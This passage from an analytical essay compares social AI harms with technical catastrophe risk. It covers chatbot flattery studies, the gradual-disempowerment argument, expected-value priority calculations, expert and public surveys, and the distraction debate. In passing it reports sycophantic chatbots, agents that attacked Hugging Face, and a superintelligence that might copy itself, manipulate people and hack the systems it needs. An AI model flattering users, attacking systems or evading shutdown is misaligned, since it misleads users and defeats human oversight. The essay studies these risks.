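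An important weakness of the live experiment is that it compared a flatterer with a harsh critic. According to an earlier preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may have arisen because the critic made people more apologetic than a balanced adviser would have done. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do, and some participants may have acted differently later.

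Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use that chatbot again for similar questions. They called the flattering and critical chatbots objective about equally often. People would probably prefer almost any chatbot to one that condemned them, so this doesn't prove they would choose flattery over tactful honesty. But it fits Anthropic's finding that Claude's users gave a thumbs up at a higher rate to conversations that could distort their judgement.

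A company that discovers such a fault therefore has a commercial reason to leave some of it in place. OpenAI withdrew its update when the flattery had become embarrassing, but users might not have complained about a milder version that they enjoyed. Engineers can measure and reduce sycophancy, and OpenAI promised after the withdrawal to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. Whether companies keep these promises when honesty loses them customers depends on their managers and on regulators. Cheng and colleagues think pressure from outside the companies will be necessary.

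### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that, unlike sycophancy, doesn't require a fault in training. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People also steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence matters more and that people overlook it because it has always been there. If AI can do what people do more cheaply, that dependence will disappear.

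Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70% of spending. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into others. AI could eventually compete for nearly all mental work. Companies can copy a trained system for the cost of the computers it runs on, and minimum wage laws don't apply to it. People who expect AI to take over an occupation may stop training for it, which would speed up the change.

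People might still grow richer as they lose influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, and consumer spending accounts for 70. If consumer spending doubles to 140 while total output grows to 2,000, mostly because AI-run businesses trade with each other, consumers' share falls from 70% to 7%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs. In the example, if AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, people with twice as much money could afford only a fifth as much of either as before.

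One argument about culture is that ideas and customs are a little like living things, in that the ones best at spreading become common. Some, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, benefit the people who adopt them, while others exploit human weaknesses. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to each other, a harmful ideology could outlive the people it ruined. AI could also produce new variants faster than societies learn to resist them.

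Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early, mostly harmless example of a cultural pattern that AI helps to preserve. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through public text, though people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining.

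Governments also depend on people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies with states funded by oil, which have less need to please their citizens. Human police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not. AI could also make surveillance good enough for governments to stop protests before they begin. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws too complicated for any voter to follow.

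The oil comparison is helpful, but it doesn't always support the argument. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners have a great deal of political influence in many democracies, though most no longer work. Political institutions can therefore survive some loss of the state's dependence on people's work, which helped create them. Neither example shows whether they would survive if almost nobody's work were needed.

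### Why governments or better AI might not prevent it

People could try to use one system to protect another. A government could, for instance, tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave citizens dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them, though they don't dismiss such measures. Letting the government control AI's influence on culture would carry a similar risk, since the government could then decide what citizens read about it. Companies that profit from AI could also spend their money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. People who had lost influence over the economy would then be less able to keep their influence over politics and culture.

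AI systems that faithfully served their users would not necessarily prevent harms caused by competition. Suppose Farah owns a haulage company and wants to keep her forty dispatchers. Her AI system tells her, truthfully, that a rival has automated the same work for a tenth of the cost and will soon take her customers. She dismisses the dispatchers to keep the business. Even excellent advice from the dispatchers' own chatbots would not restore their jobs. Both owners' systems did what their users wanted, but competition still led to the dismissals, and neither owner could have changed that alone.

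Countries face the same difficulty. A state that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind states that didn't, so Kulveit and colleagues think such limits need international agreement. They expect the limits mostly to buy time. They say nobody has a convincing plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and they do not estimate how likely it is. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, gave a personal estimate in 2024 of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. Most of that 50% depended on events he expected between 2030 and 2040.

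### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative one comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights make one another worse and end in collapse.

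Small harms can matter a great deal in this way. Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1% chance each year of suffering a shock it can't survive. Over a century, the chance is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

If accumulated damage raises the yearly chance to 1%, it becomes

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the final shock might be a war or an epidemic unrelated to AI, and historians could disagree about whether AI was to blame. In the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, civilisation could continue to grow richer after people had lost their influence over it. Both scenarios count as existential because the losses could not be reversed.

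Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates dangers that arise when a model fails from those that arise when it succeeds at something people don't want. Gradual disempowerment belongs mainly with the second, since better AI would replace people faster. It could end with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power, which is also the outcome in the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument about misaligned AI. A social harm can therefore be as large as the catastrophe that technical researchers fear, so people who think the main risks of AI are human needn't accept that their concerns are less serious than extinction. But this argument shows only that such a harm is possible, and it leaves open whether people would allow it to happen.

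### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that both gradual scenarios portray people as too passive. He objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes many processes that make matters worse and hardly any that would slow them down. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He expects highly skilled workers to be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

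He also expects countries to take different paths rather than slide at the same speed, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies. Fear of superhuman AI could also become so strong that people redirect or stop its development before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is a small example of a public reaction that could grow.

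This is a good criticism of any forecast in which society declines smoothly without a fight, but it is less effective against the claim that people could lose. The machine-breakers did lose, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from them, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns a future in which employers no longer need anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also considered revolt in their original paper, and argued that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress it. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any uprising, and that a failed uprising could strengthen those already in power. If he is right about resistance, the future is harder to predict, but he does not estimate how much resistance lowers the risk.

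People would have the best chance of resisting while they still had votes, savings and jobs that others needed them to do. Well-aligned AI might help by warning voters that a law would weaken them, exposing hidden lobbying, or helping millions of people with a common interest negotiate together. Kulveit and colleagues similarly recommend AI "delegates" that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with an automated economy. But they think aligning individual systems is not enough, because institutions also have to give people real influence. A company could also afford far more computing power for its delegates than a dismissed dispatcher could for hers.

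How much AI delegates could help also depends on whether developers can solve the technical problem of making them reliably serve the people they represent. If developers can't, a user may lose influence without knowing it. A sycophantic delegate would be particularly dangerous because it might assure her that all was well.

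## How to compare the two kinds of risk

A social harm such as the gradual loss of human influence might be as large as a technical catastrophe. But a government or charity needs to know more than the possible size of a harm to decide what to work on first. When people say that one risk "deserves priority", they may mean that it threatens more harm in total, that the next pound spent on it would do more good, or that its victims have a stronger claim to help.

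### Three meanings of priority

In a hypothetical case, Ruth runs a charity and has £1 million to spend on one of three problems. She calculates expected harm by multiplying the size of each possible harm, in arbitrary units, by its probability.

| Problem | Expected harm | Harm that £1 million would prevent | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A future AI system escapes human control | 1,000 | 1 | Everyone, including those who built it |
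| Chatbots flatter people who ask for advice | 200 | 4 | People who chose to use a chatbot |
| Faulty software accuses poor families of benefit fraud | 10 | 0.5 | Families who had no say in the matter |

Ruth would choose the first problem if she wanted to tackle the largest expected harm, and the second if she wanted her money to prevent as much harm as possible. She might still choose the third, because the families have little to fall back on and nobody asked them whether they wanted the software. Her answer could also change from year to year. If ten other charities started working on flattery, another £1 million spent on it might achieve much less.

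Official guidance can confuse these meanings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an international standard, ISO 31000, that advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact and divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. Under that rule Ruth would put more than 80% of her money into preventing an escape, although the same money would prevent four times as much harm if she spent it on reducing flattery. The rule works only if the largest risks are also the ones that effort reduces most.

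### Working out the expected benefit

If a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, an effort that cuts its probability by a fraction *f* prevents an expected loss of

*f* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and some amount of effort would cut that chance by a hundredth, to 0.99%. On average, the effort prevents 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the loss the catastrophe would cause. Suppose also that a social harm is certain to happen, and the same effort could instead reduce it by a hundredth, or 0.01. Working on the catastrophe is then better only if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as the social harm. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the effort prevents 0.001 of the loss, so the catastrophe would have to be more than 10 times as bad.

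These thresholds assume that both problems respond equally well to effort. In general, the catastrophe must be more than *f*(social) / (*f*(catastrophe) × *p*) times as bad.

| Chance of catastrophe | Effort cuts that chance by | Effort cuts the social harm by | Catastrophe must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 times as bad |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 10 times as bad |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 times as bad |
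| 1% | 1% | 5% | 500 times as bad |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 2 times as bad |

A tenfold error in estimating how much effort reduces a risk matters as much as a tenfold error in estimating its probability, but public debate is mostly about the probability. Researchers can sometimes measure how well a remedy for a social harm works. Bastani and colleagues, for example, found that a chatbot that gave hints avoided most of the damage to pupils' test results. Nobody can observe a fall in the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%, so any figure for the benefit of work to prevent catastrophe is a guess.

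The answer also depends on how long each loss would last. Suppose the catastrophe would do five times as much harm per year as the social harm. If people would repair the social harm after 20 years but live with the catastrophe for 1,000, the catastrophe is 5 × 1,000 / 20 = 250 times as bad overall, which justifies putting it first even at a 1% chance. If the social harm would also last 1,000 years, the catastrophe is only five times as bad, which doesn't justify putting it first even at a 10% chance. People who worry about a permanent loss of human influence are in effect denying that social harms are reversible.

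A society can also recover from a harm even when its victims can't. Schools could start teaching essay-writing again within a few years, but students who left before then would have missed the chance to learn it there.

### The case from scale and permanence

Suppose AI's social effects made everyone's life 1% worse. Extinction would be about 100 times as bad for people alive today, since it would take away everything they had left. If the chance of extinction were 1% and remedies for both problems were equally effective, working on either would do the same expected good. If the chance were 10%, working to prevent extinction would do ten times as much.

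Future generations could make the gap far larger. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom supposed that Earth would stay habitable for a billion years and could support a billion people at a time. That leaves room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, in expectation,

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

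or 100 million. The philosopher Toby Ord argues similarly in *The Precipice* (2020) that an existential catastrophe would destroy humanity's long-term potential as well as the people then alive. He put the chance of one from misaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Bostrom and Ord stress that humanity would get only one chance.

This argument counts people who may never exist, and many philosophers doubt that failing to create a happy person harms anyone. Someone who doesn't count those people can still think extinction terrible, because about eight billion people would die and lose what they hoped for. But a widespread social harm can more easily be as bad as extinction if only the living count.

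The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different difficulty, that surviving AI is worth less if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, humanity could expect to last only about another 1,000 years. With eight billion people living 80 years each, that would mean 100 billion more lives, a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's figure. A millionth of a percentage point of 100 billion is only 1,000 lives.

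The large numbers also apply only to disasters from which nobody recovers. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that civilisation could collapse without humanity dying out. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% but thinks only one in ten such catastrophes would be permanent, the argument from future generations applies only to the 1% chance of a permanent one.

### The case from certainty and fairness

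Some social harms are already happening. Saeri and colleagues mention violations of privacy, discriminatory decisions and fraud with forged videos. In an expected-value calculation, these harms already have a probability of one, so their certainty isn't an additional reason to put them first. The practical advantage of working on current harms is that researchers can find out whether a remedy works and drop it if it doesn't.

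However, the harms central to the human-risk claim are less certain than fraud. Experiments have found small effects on loneliness and mixed effects on learning, and nobody has yet tested whether chatbots make people want less human company. It would be misleading to treat a permanent decline in friendship as certain just because some people are unhappy with their chatbots today.

Present harms also have identifiable victims. A woman whose face appears in a forged pornographic video can explain what happened to her and ask for help. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people send money for a particular six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but hardly react to news that a lack of tax revenue will cause more hospital deaths. This may be only a bias, since the unnamed patients will be just as real. But some moral philosophers think we should consider each person's complaint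 separately, so that one person's certain and serious injury can outweigh a slight risk to each of many others.

That view doesn't clearly prioritise preventing present harms over preventing extinction. The potential victims of extinction are also identifiable, since they include everyone alive, and each of them would have a serious complaint about facing a 1% chance of being killed.

Fairness also depends on who profits from a risk and who suffers from it. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable. They held developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because the people who could prevent the harm have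 less reason to if others would bear most of it.

People's lack of consent to a risk is a strong reason to make developers pay for the damage they cause, but it applies to both kinds of risk. A family wrongly accused of fraud didn't choose the software, and most people haven't agreed to any chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Compensation works only for the family, since a company can't compensate people who have died. Someone who puts the worst-off first could still reasonably give priority to present harms, because poor people have fewer ways to protect themselves from faulty decisions, while extinction would kill rich and poor alike.

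### Probabilities nobody can check

Critics object to basing decisions on the probability of losing control of advanced AI because there are no past cases to estimate it from, as there are for house fires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of catastrophe ranging from less than 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If the remedies were equally effective, the catastrophe would have to be more than 10,000 times as bad as the social harm to deserve equal priority under LeCun's estimate, but barely worse under Yampolskiy's. The estimates also measure different things, since some cover only extinction and others include permanent disempowerment. Waiting to see what happens wouldn't show which estimate was right, because humanity could survive a 50% chance of destruction or succumb to a 1% chance.

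Defenders reply that people can't avoid judging the odds. A government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it acts as if the probability were close to zero, and it can't verify that either. Often it doesn't need a precise figure. If extinction would be 100 times as bad as some social harm, and the remedies are equally effective, the government only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1%.

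Some forecasters also have track records that others can check. According to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and experienced forecasters for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time. Someone who predicts next year's AI progress well may still judge the chance of extinction badly, but readers can at least use the record to identify people who are consistently overconfident.

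The reply is convincing for probabilities like 1% or 10%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Most homeowners insure against fires that are far less likely. But the reply is weak when the whole case for an effort depends on reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, because nobody can tell such an effort from one that does nothing or makes matters slightly worse. Anyone could then claim priority for a favourite project by linking it to a large enough disaster.

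### Three arguments against putting catastrophe first

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments that critics have made mostly in newspapers and interviews. One, the distraction argument, is that concern about future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The other two are about how people could prevent a catastrophe.

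The argument from human frailty begins with the claim that AI could destroy humanity only through human failings, such as recklessness, greed or poor regulation. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and people have good reasons to reduce them anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeovers. If this were right, Ruth would not have to choose between the two risks, since the same work would reduce both.

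Swoboda and colleagues answer that researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce discoveries that become dangerous when others combine them. A defender of the argument could call that lack of coordination a human failing too. But if every technological accident counts as human failure, the advice to reduce human failure is too broad to act on. To find out which failings matter most, people would also have to study the same scenarios that defenders consider a poor use of money. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough, especially if a superintelligence leaves only one chance to get things right. They point out that Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one leading expert must be fundamentally wrong.

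These replies refute the claim that takeover scenarios need little separate attention. They don't refute the more modest claim that measures useful against both kinds of risk, such as stronger powers for outside inspectors, are a good place to start.

The checkpoints argument is that people will have several opportunities to stop a dangerous AI before it can kill them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

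Swoboda and colleagues think the opportunities after a superintelligence exists are unreliable, since it could copy itself, manipulate people and hack into the systems it needed. They see more hope in stopping beforehand, but only if people could recognise the danger and agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. (Uuk works for that institute.)

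Their first reply applies only to a superintelligence. Less capable systems leave more opportunities to intervene, as when OpenAI ended the runs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Their second reply also looks a little too pessimistic now. OpenAI has paused some training on its own, and Insider.gr reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly called for slower development. But the checkpoints argument depends on a binding agreement among competitors, and neither of these is one.

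Swoboda and colleagues conclude that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to lower the priority of existential risk. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that existential risk should come first. To show that, they would also have to compare what extra effort could achieve against each kind of risk, which they don't attempt.

### How researchers rank the risks

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, before the incidents of 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

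The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 survey. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

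The same researchers rank the risks differently when asked what worries them. AI Impacts asked them which developments over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 83% chose the easier spread of false information, such as forged videos, while 77% chose large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% chose powerful AI with badly set goals.

These answers are compatible. A researcher might think that a flood of false information is certain and an AI takeover is 10% likely, and so worry more about false information day to day. She could still give priority to preventing a takeover if she thought it would be more than ten times as bad and equally easy to prevent.

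Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of people who fear catastrophe. Results also depend on who answers. When the audience at a Harvard event about AI existential risk answered a similar question beforehand, their median was around 50%.

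AI researchers seldom mention extinction when they describe their concerns in their own words. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team sorted thousands of open answers by hand and found researchers' concerns more varied, immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that most respondents in a small online survey of 103 researchers, run by the website Cybernews in October 2026, saw the major risks in how people use AI and in its effects on society.

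Saeri and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by having experts rate the probability and severity of every risk on the same scale. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. With practical safeguards in place, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, including inequality and unemployment as well as dangerous AI capabilities. They rated dangerous capabilities and competition between developers as the most severe risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when the experts named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by disinformation at 22.1%.

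The scale's top grade, "catastrophic", covers harms of very different sizes, a serious weakness that Saeri and colleagues partly acknowledge. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or damage to democracy across a civilisation. Treating the first two as equal values a life at $100,000. American regulators commonly use more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths 100 times as bad as the financial loss. The top grade also has no upper limit. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as a disaster that just qualified, yet both would score five out of five. Ratings like these can't test the argument from scale, which depends on that difference.

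### What other experts and the public expect

Some surveys ask directly about the harms that concern Leo XIV and Eisikovits. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so its results should represent the country fairly well. It asked whether the increased use of AI in society would make people better or worse at various things. For thinking creatively, 53% expected people to get worse and 16% expected them to get better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%, according to Futurism.

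Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center put similar questions to 301 technology experts between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked how a "Humanity-Plus-AI future" was likely to affect twelve human capacities by 2035, compared with when people didn't use advanced AI. These are six of the results in its *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025).

| Capacity | More negative than positive change | More positive than negative change |
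|---|---|---|
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 50% | 21% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% |
| Acting independently | 44% | 29% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% |

The centre claims in its summary that "most" of the experts expected mainly negative change in nine capacities, but no more than 50% expected it in any one of them. Half of the experts expected the overall effect on being human to be good and bad in roughly equal measure, while 23% expected mostly bad changes and 16% mostly good ones. The centre chose whom to invite, and Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* calls the survey non-scientific.

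The experts were more hopeful about creativity than Pew's respondents. Elon University later surveyed American adults, who also expected more harm than good for all twelve capacities, according to its report *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*. The experts may understand the technology better, or they may be more optimistic because they like it and work with it. Neither group's expectations are evidence of what will happen to people's creativity, which researchers can measure more directly.

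Many people also fear technical catastrophe. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico in September 2026, and 55% to 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (Irtafax, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026). The poll came soon after news of the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, so some of the fear may fade.

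The Pew and Politico results don't show which risk people would put first, because respondents never had to choose between the two. Someone can expect AI to damage friendships, see a moderate risk of extinction, and still want the government to spend its next million on hospitals. Even the researchers' answers don't show how much extra effort would help. People who build AI models also have no special expertise in weighing a lost friendship against a lost life.

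Surveys matter more for questions of fairness, because companies are imposing these risks on people who haven't agreed to them. People have a right to a say in whether companies may risk extinction, even if they can't estimate its probability correctly. In the Politico poll, between 45% and 51% of respondents in each country thought AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue.

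## Whether attention to one risk takes from the other

People answering a survey can worry about every risk at once, but front-page space and research budgets are limited. The distraction argument starts from such limits. According to Roytburg and Miller, the argument among AI ethics researchers is usually that an overriding focus on unlikely disasters takes limited talent, funding and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. On this view, those people must in effect wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

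If this is right, even a well-founded warning about extinction does some damage. But the argument combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. Talk of extinction might draw students away from research on biased software without making the public any less worried about it. Companies might also profit from such talk even if it distracts no one.

### The dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation

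In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, puts the audience for his posts at 100 million people. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

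The British magazine Prospect quotes two academics who objected to the alarm. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thought journalists were treating industry insiders as authorities and either ignoring the industry's critics or labelling them sceptics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, was more concerned about regulation. If governments build it around "a future fantasy", he wrote, "we lose sight of where the real power lies" and give up the hard work of governing the technology that exists.

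Bender went further in November, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), where she agreed when asked whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy. She argued that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem both describe an all-powerful technology that is inevitable and about to arrive. A customer who believes either group has a reason to buy the technology as soon as possible.

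Other critics disagree about what the alarm draws attention away from. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* argues that governments already have proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, and that apocalyptic fantasies are a "useful distraction" for anyone who opposes using those methods. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that quarrels over corporate motives and machine consciousness have overshadowed careful analysis of the dangers, including catastrophic ones. On this view, warnings of catastrophe can make it harder to prevent.

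### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and the opening lines of the articles, all about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

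Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how significant they would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few would probably look significant by luck, so they adjusted the *P* values. An adjusted value below 0.05 usually counts as significant. These are the main effects of the headlines about extinction.

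| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | +0.28 on a scale of 1 to 5 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | +0.25 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | +0.18 on a scale of 1 to 5 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | +0.12 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | +0.36 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.37 |
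| Immediate harm is likely | June | +0.07 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would be significant | May | −0.42 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would be significant | June | +0.11 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.67 |

Only one of the six results for immediate harm points towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger June experiment found no such drop. A simple average of the two is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any effect is probably small. In February, headlines about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm. In June, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

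This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. Hoes was rightly cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

But the experiments don't test the main way a newspaper could distract its readers. If an editor replaces an article about faulty benefits software with one about extinction, readers lose what the first article would have taught them. A comparison with people who read no headlines can't measure that loss. The participants also rated each risk separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between risks.

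A survey experiment can't show what happens to budgets or laws. Public opinion could stay the same while five members of a grants committee changed their minds. Reading five headlines on a screen is also a poor substitute for the months officials spend listening to lobbyists, party leaders and one another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers the experiments evidence against distraction in individuals, but it also leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

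A question that forces people to choose is a little closer to a real decision. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to name only three of 24 risks, 23.5% chose concentration of power, 21.6% loss of a shared sense of reality and 21.6% dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Even with only three choices, these experts divided their concern fairly evenly between human and technical risks.

Stories about present harms compete for space with news of AI product launches as well as with warnings of extinction. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Felix Simon, who researches AI and the news at Oxford, says that coverage concentrates on big model releases and underestimates the effects AI already has. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, misses follow-up articles that report, months later, whether a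 product worked and what harm it did. If an editor dropped every article about extinction, more coverage of product launches might fill the space.

Bender's own podcast contains some evidence that the public wasn't distracted. In the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), she and her co-host Alex Hanna write that American voters widely rejected AI's promoters and new data centres in the November elections. If so, two months of news about extinction had not made voters forget the data centres being built near them. Bender and Hanna complain that leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to AI safety groups, whom the hosts call "grifters".

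### Researchers' time

Roytburg and Miller looked for the divide between AI safety and AI ethics in published research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". The search returned many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else.

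Of the remaining 6,442 papers, Roytburg and Miller labelled 2,874 as purely safety and 2,959 as purely ethics, because each paper's keywords all came from one list. They labelled the other 609 as mixed. The labels are sometimes arbitrary. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics one, though researchers who use either word may be studying how the same model reaches its decisions.

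Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure would have been about 51% if the purely safety and purely ethics authors had chosen co-authors at random from the two groups combined.

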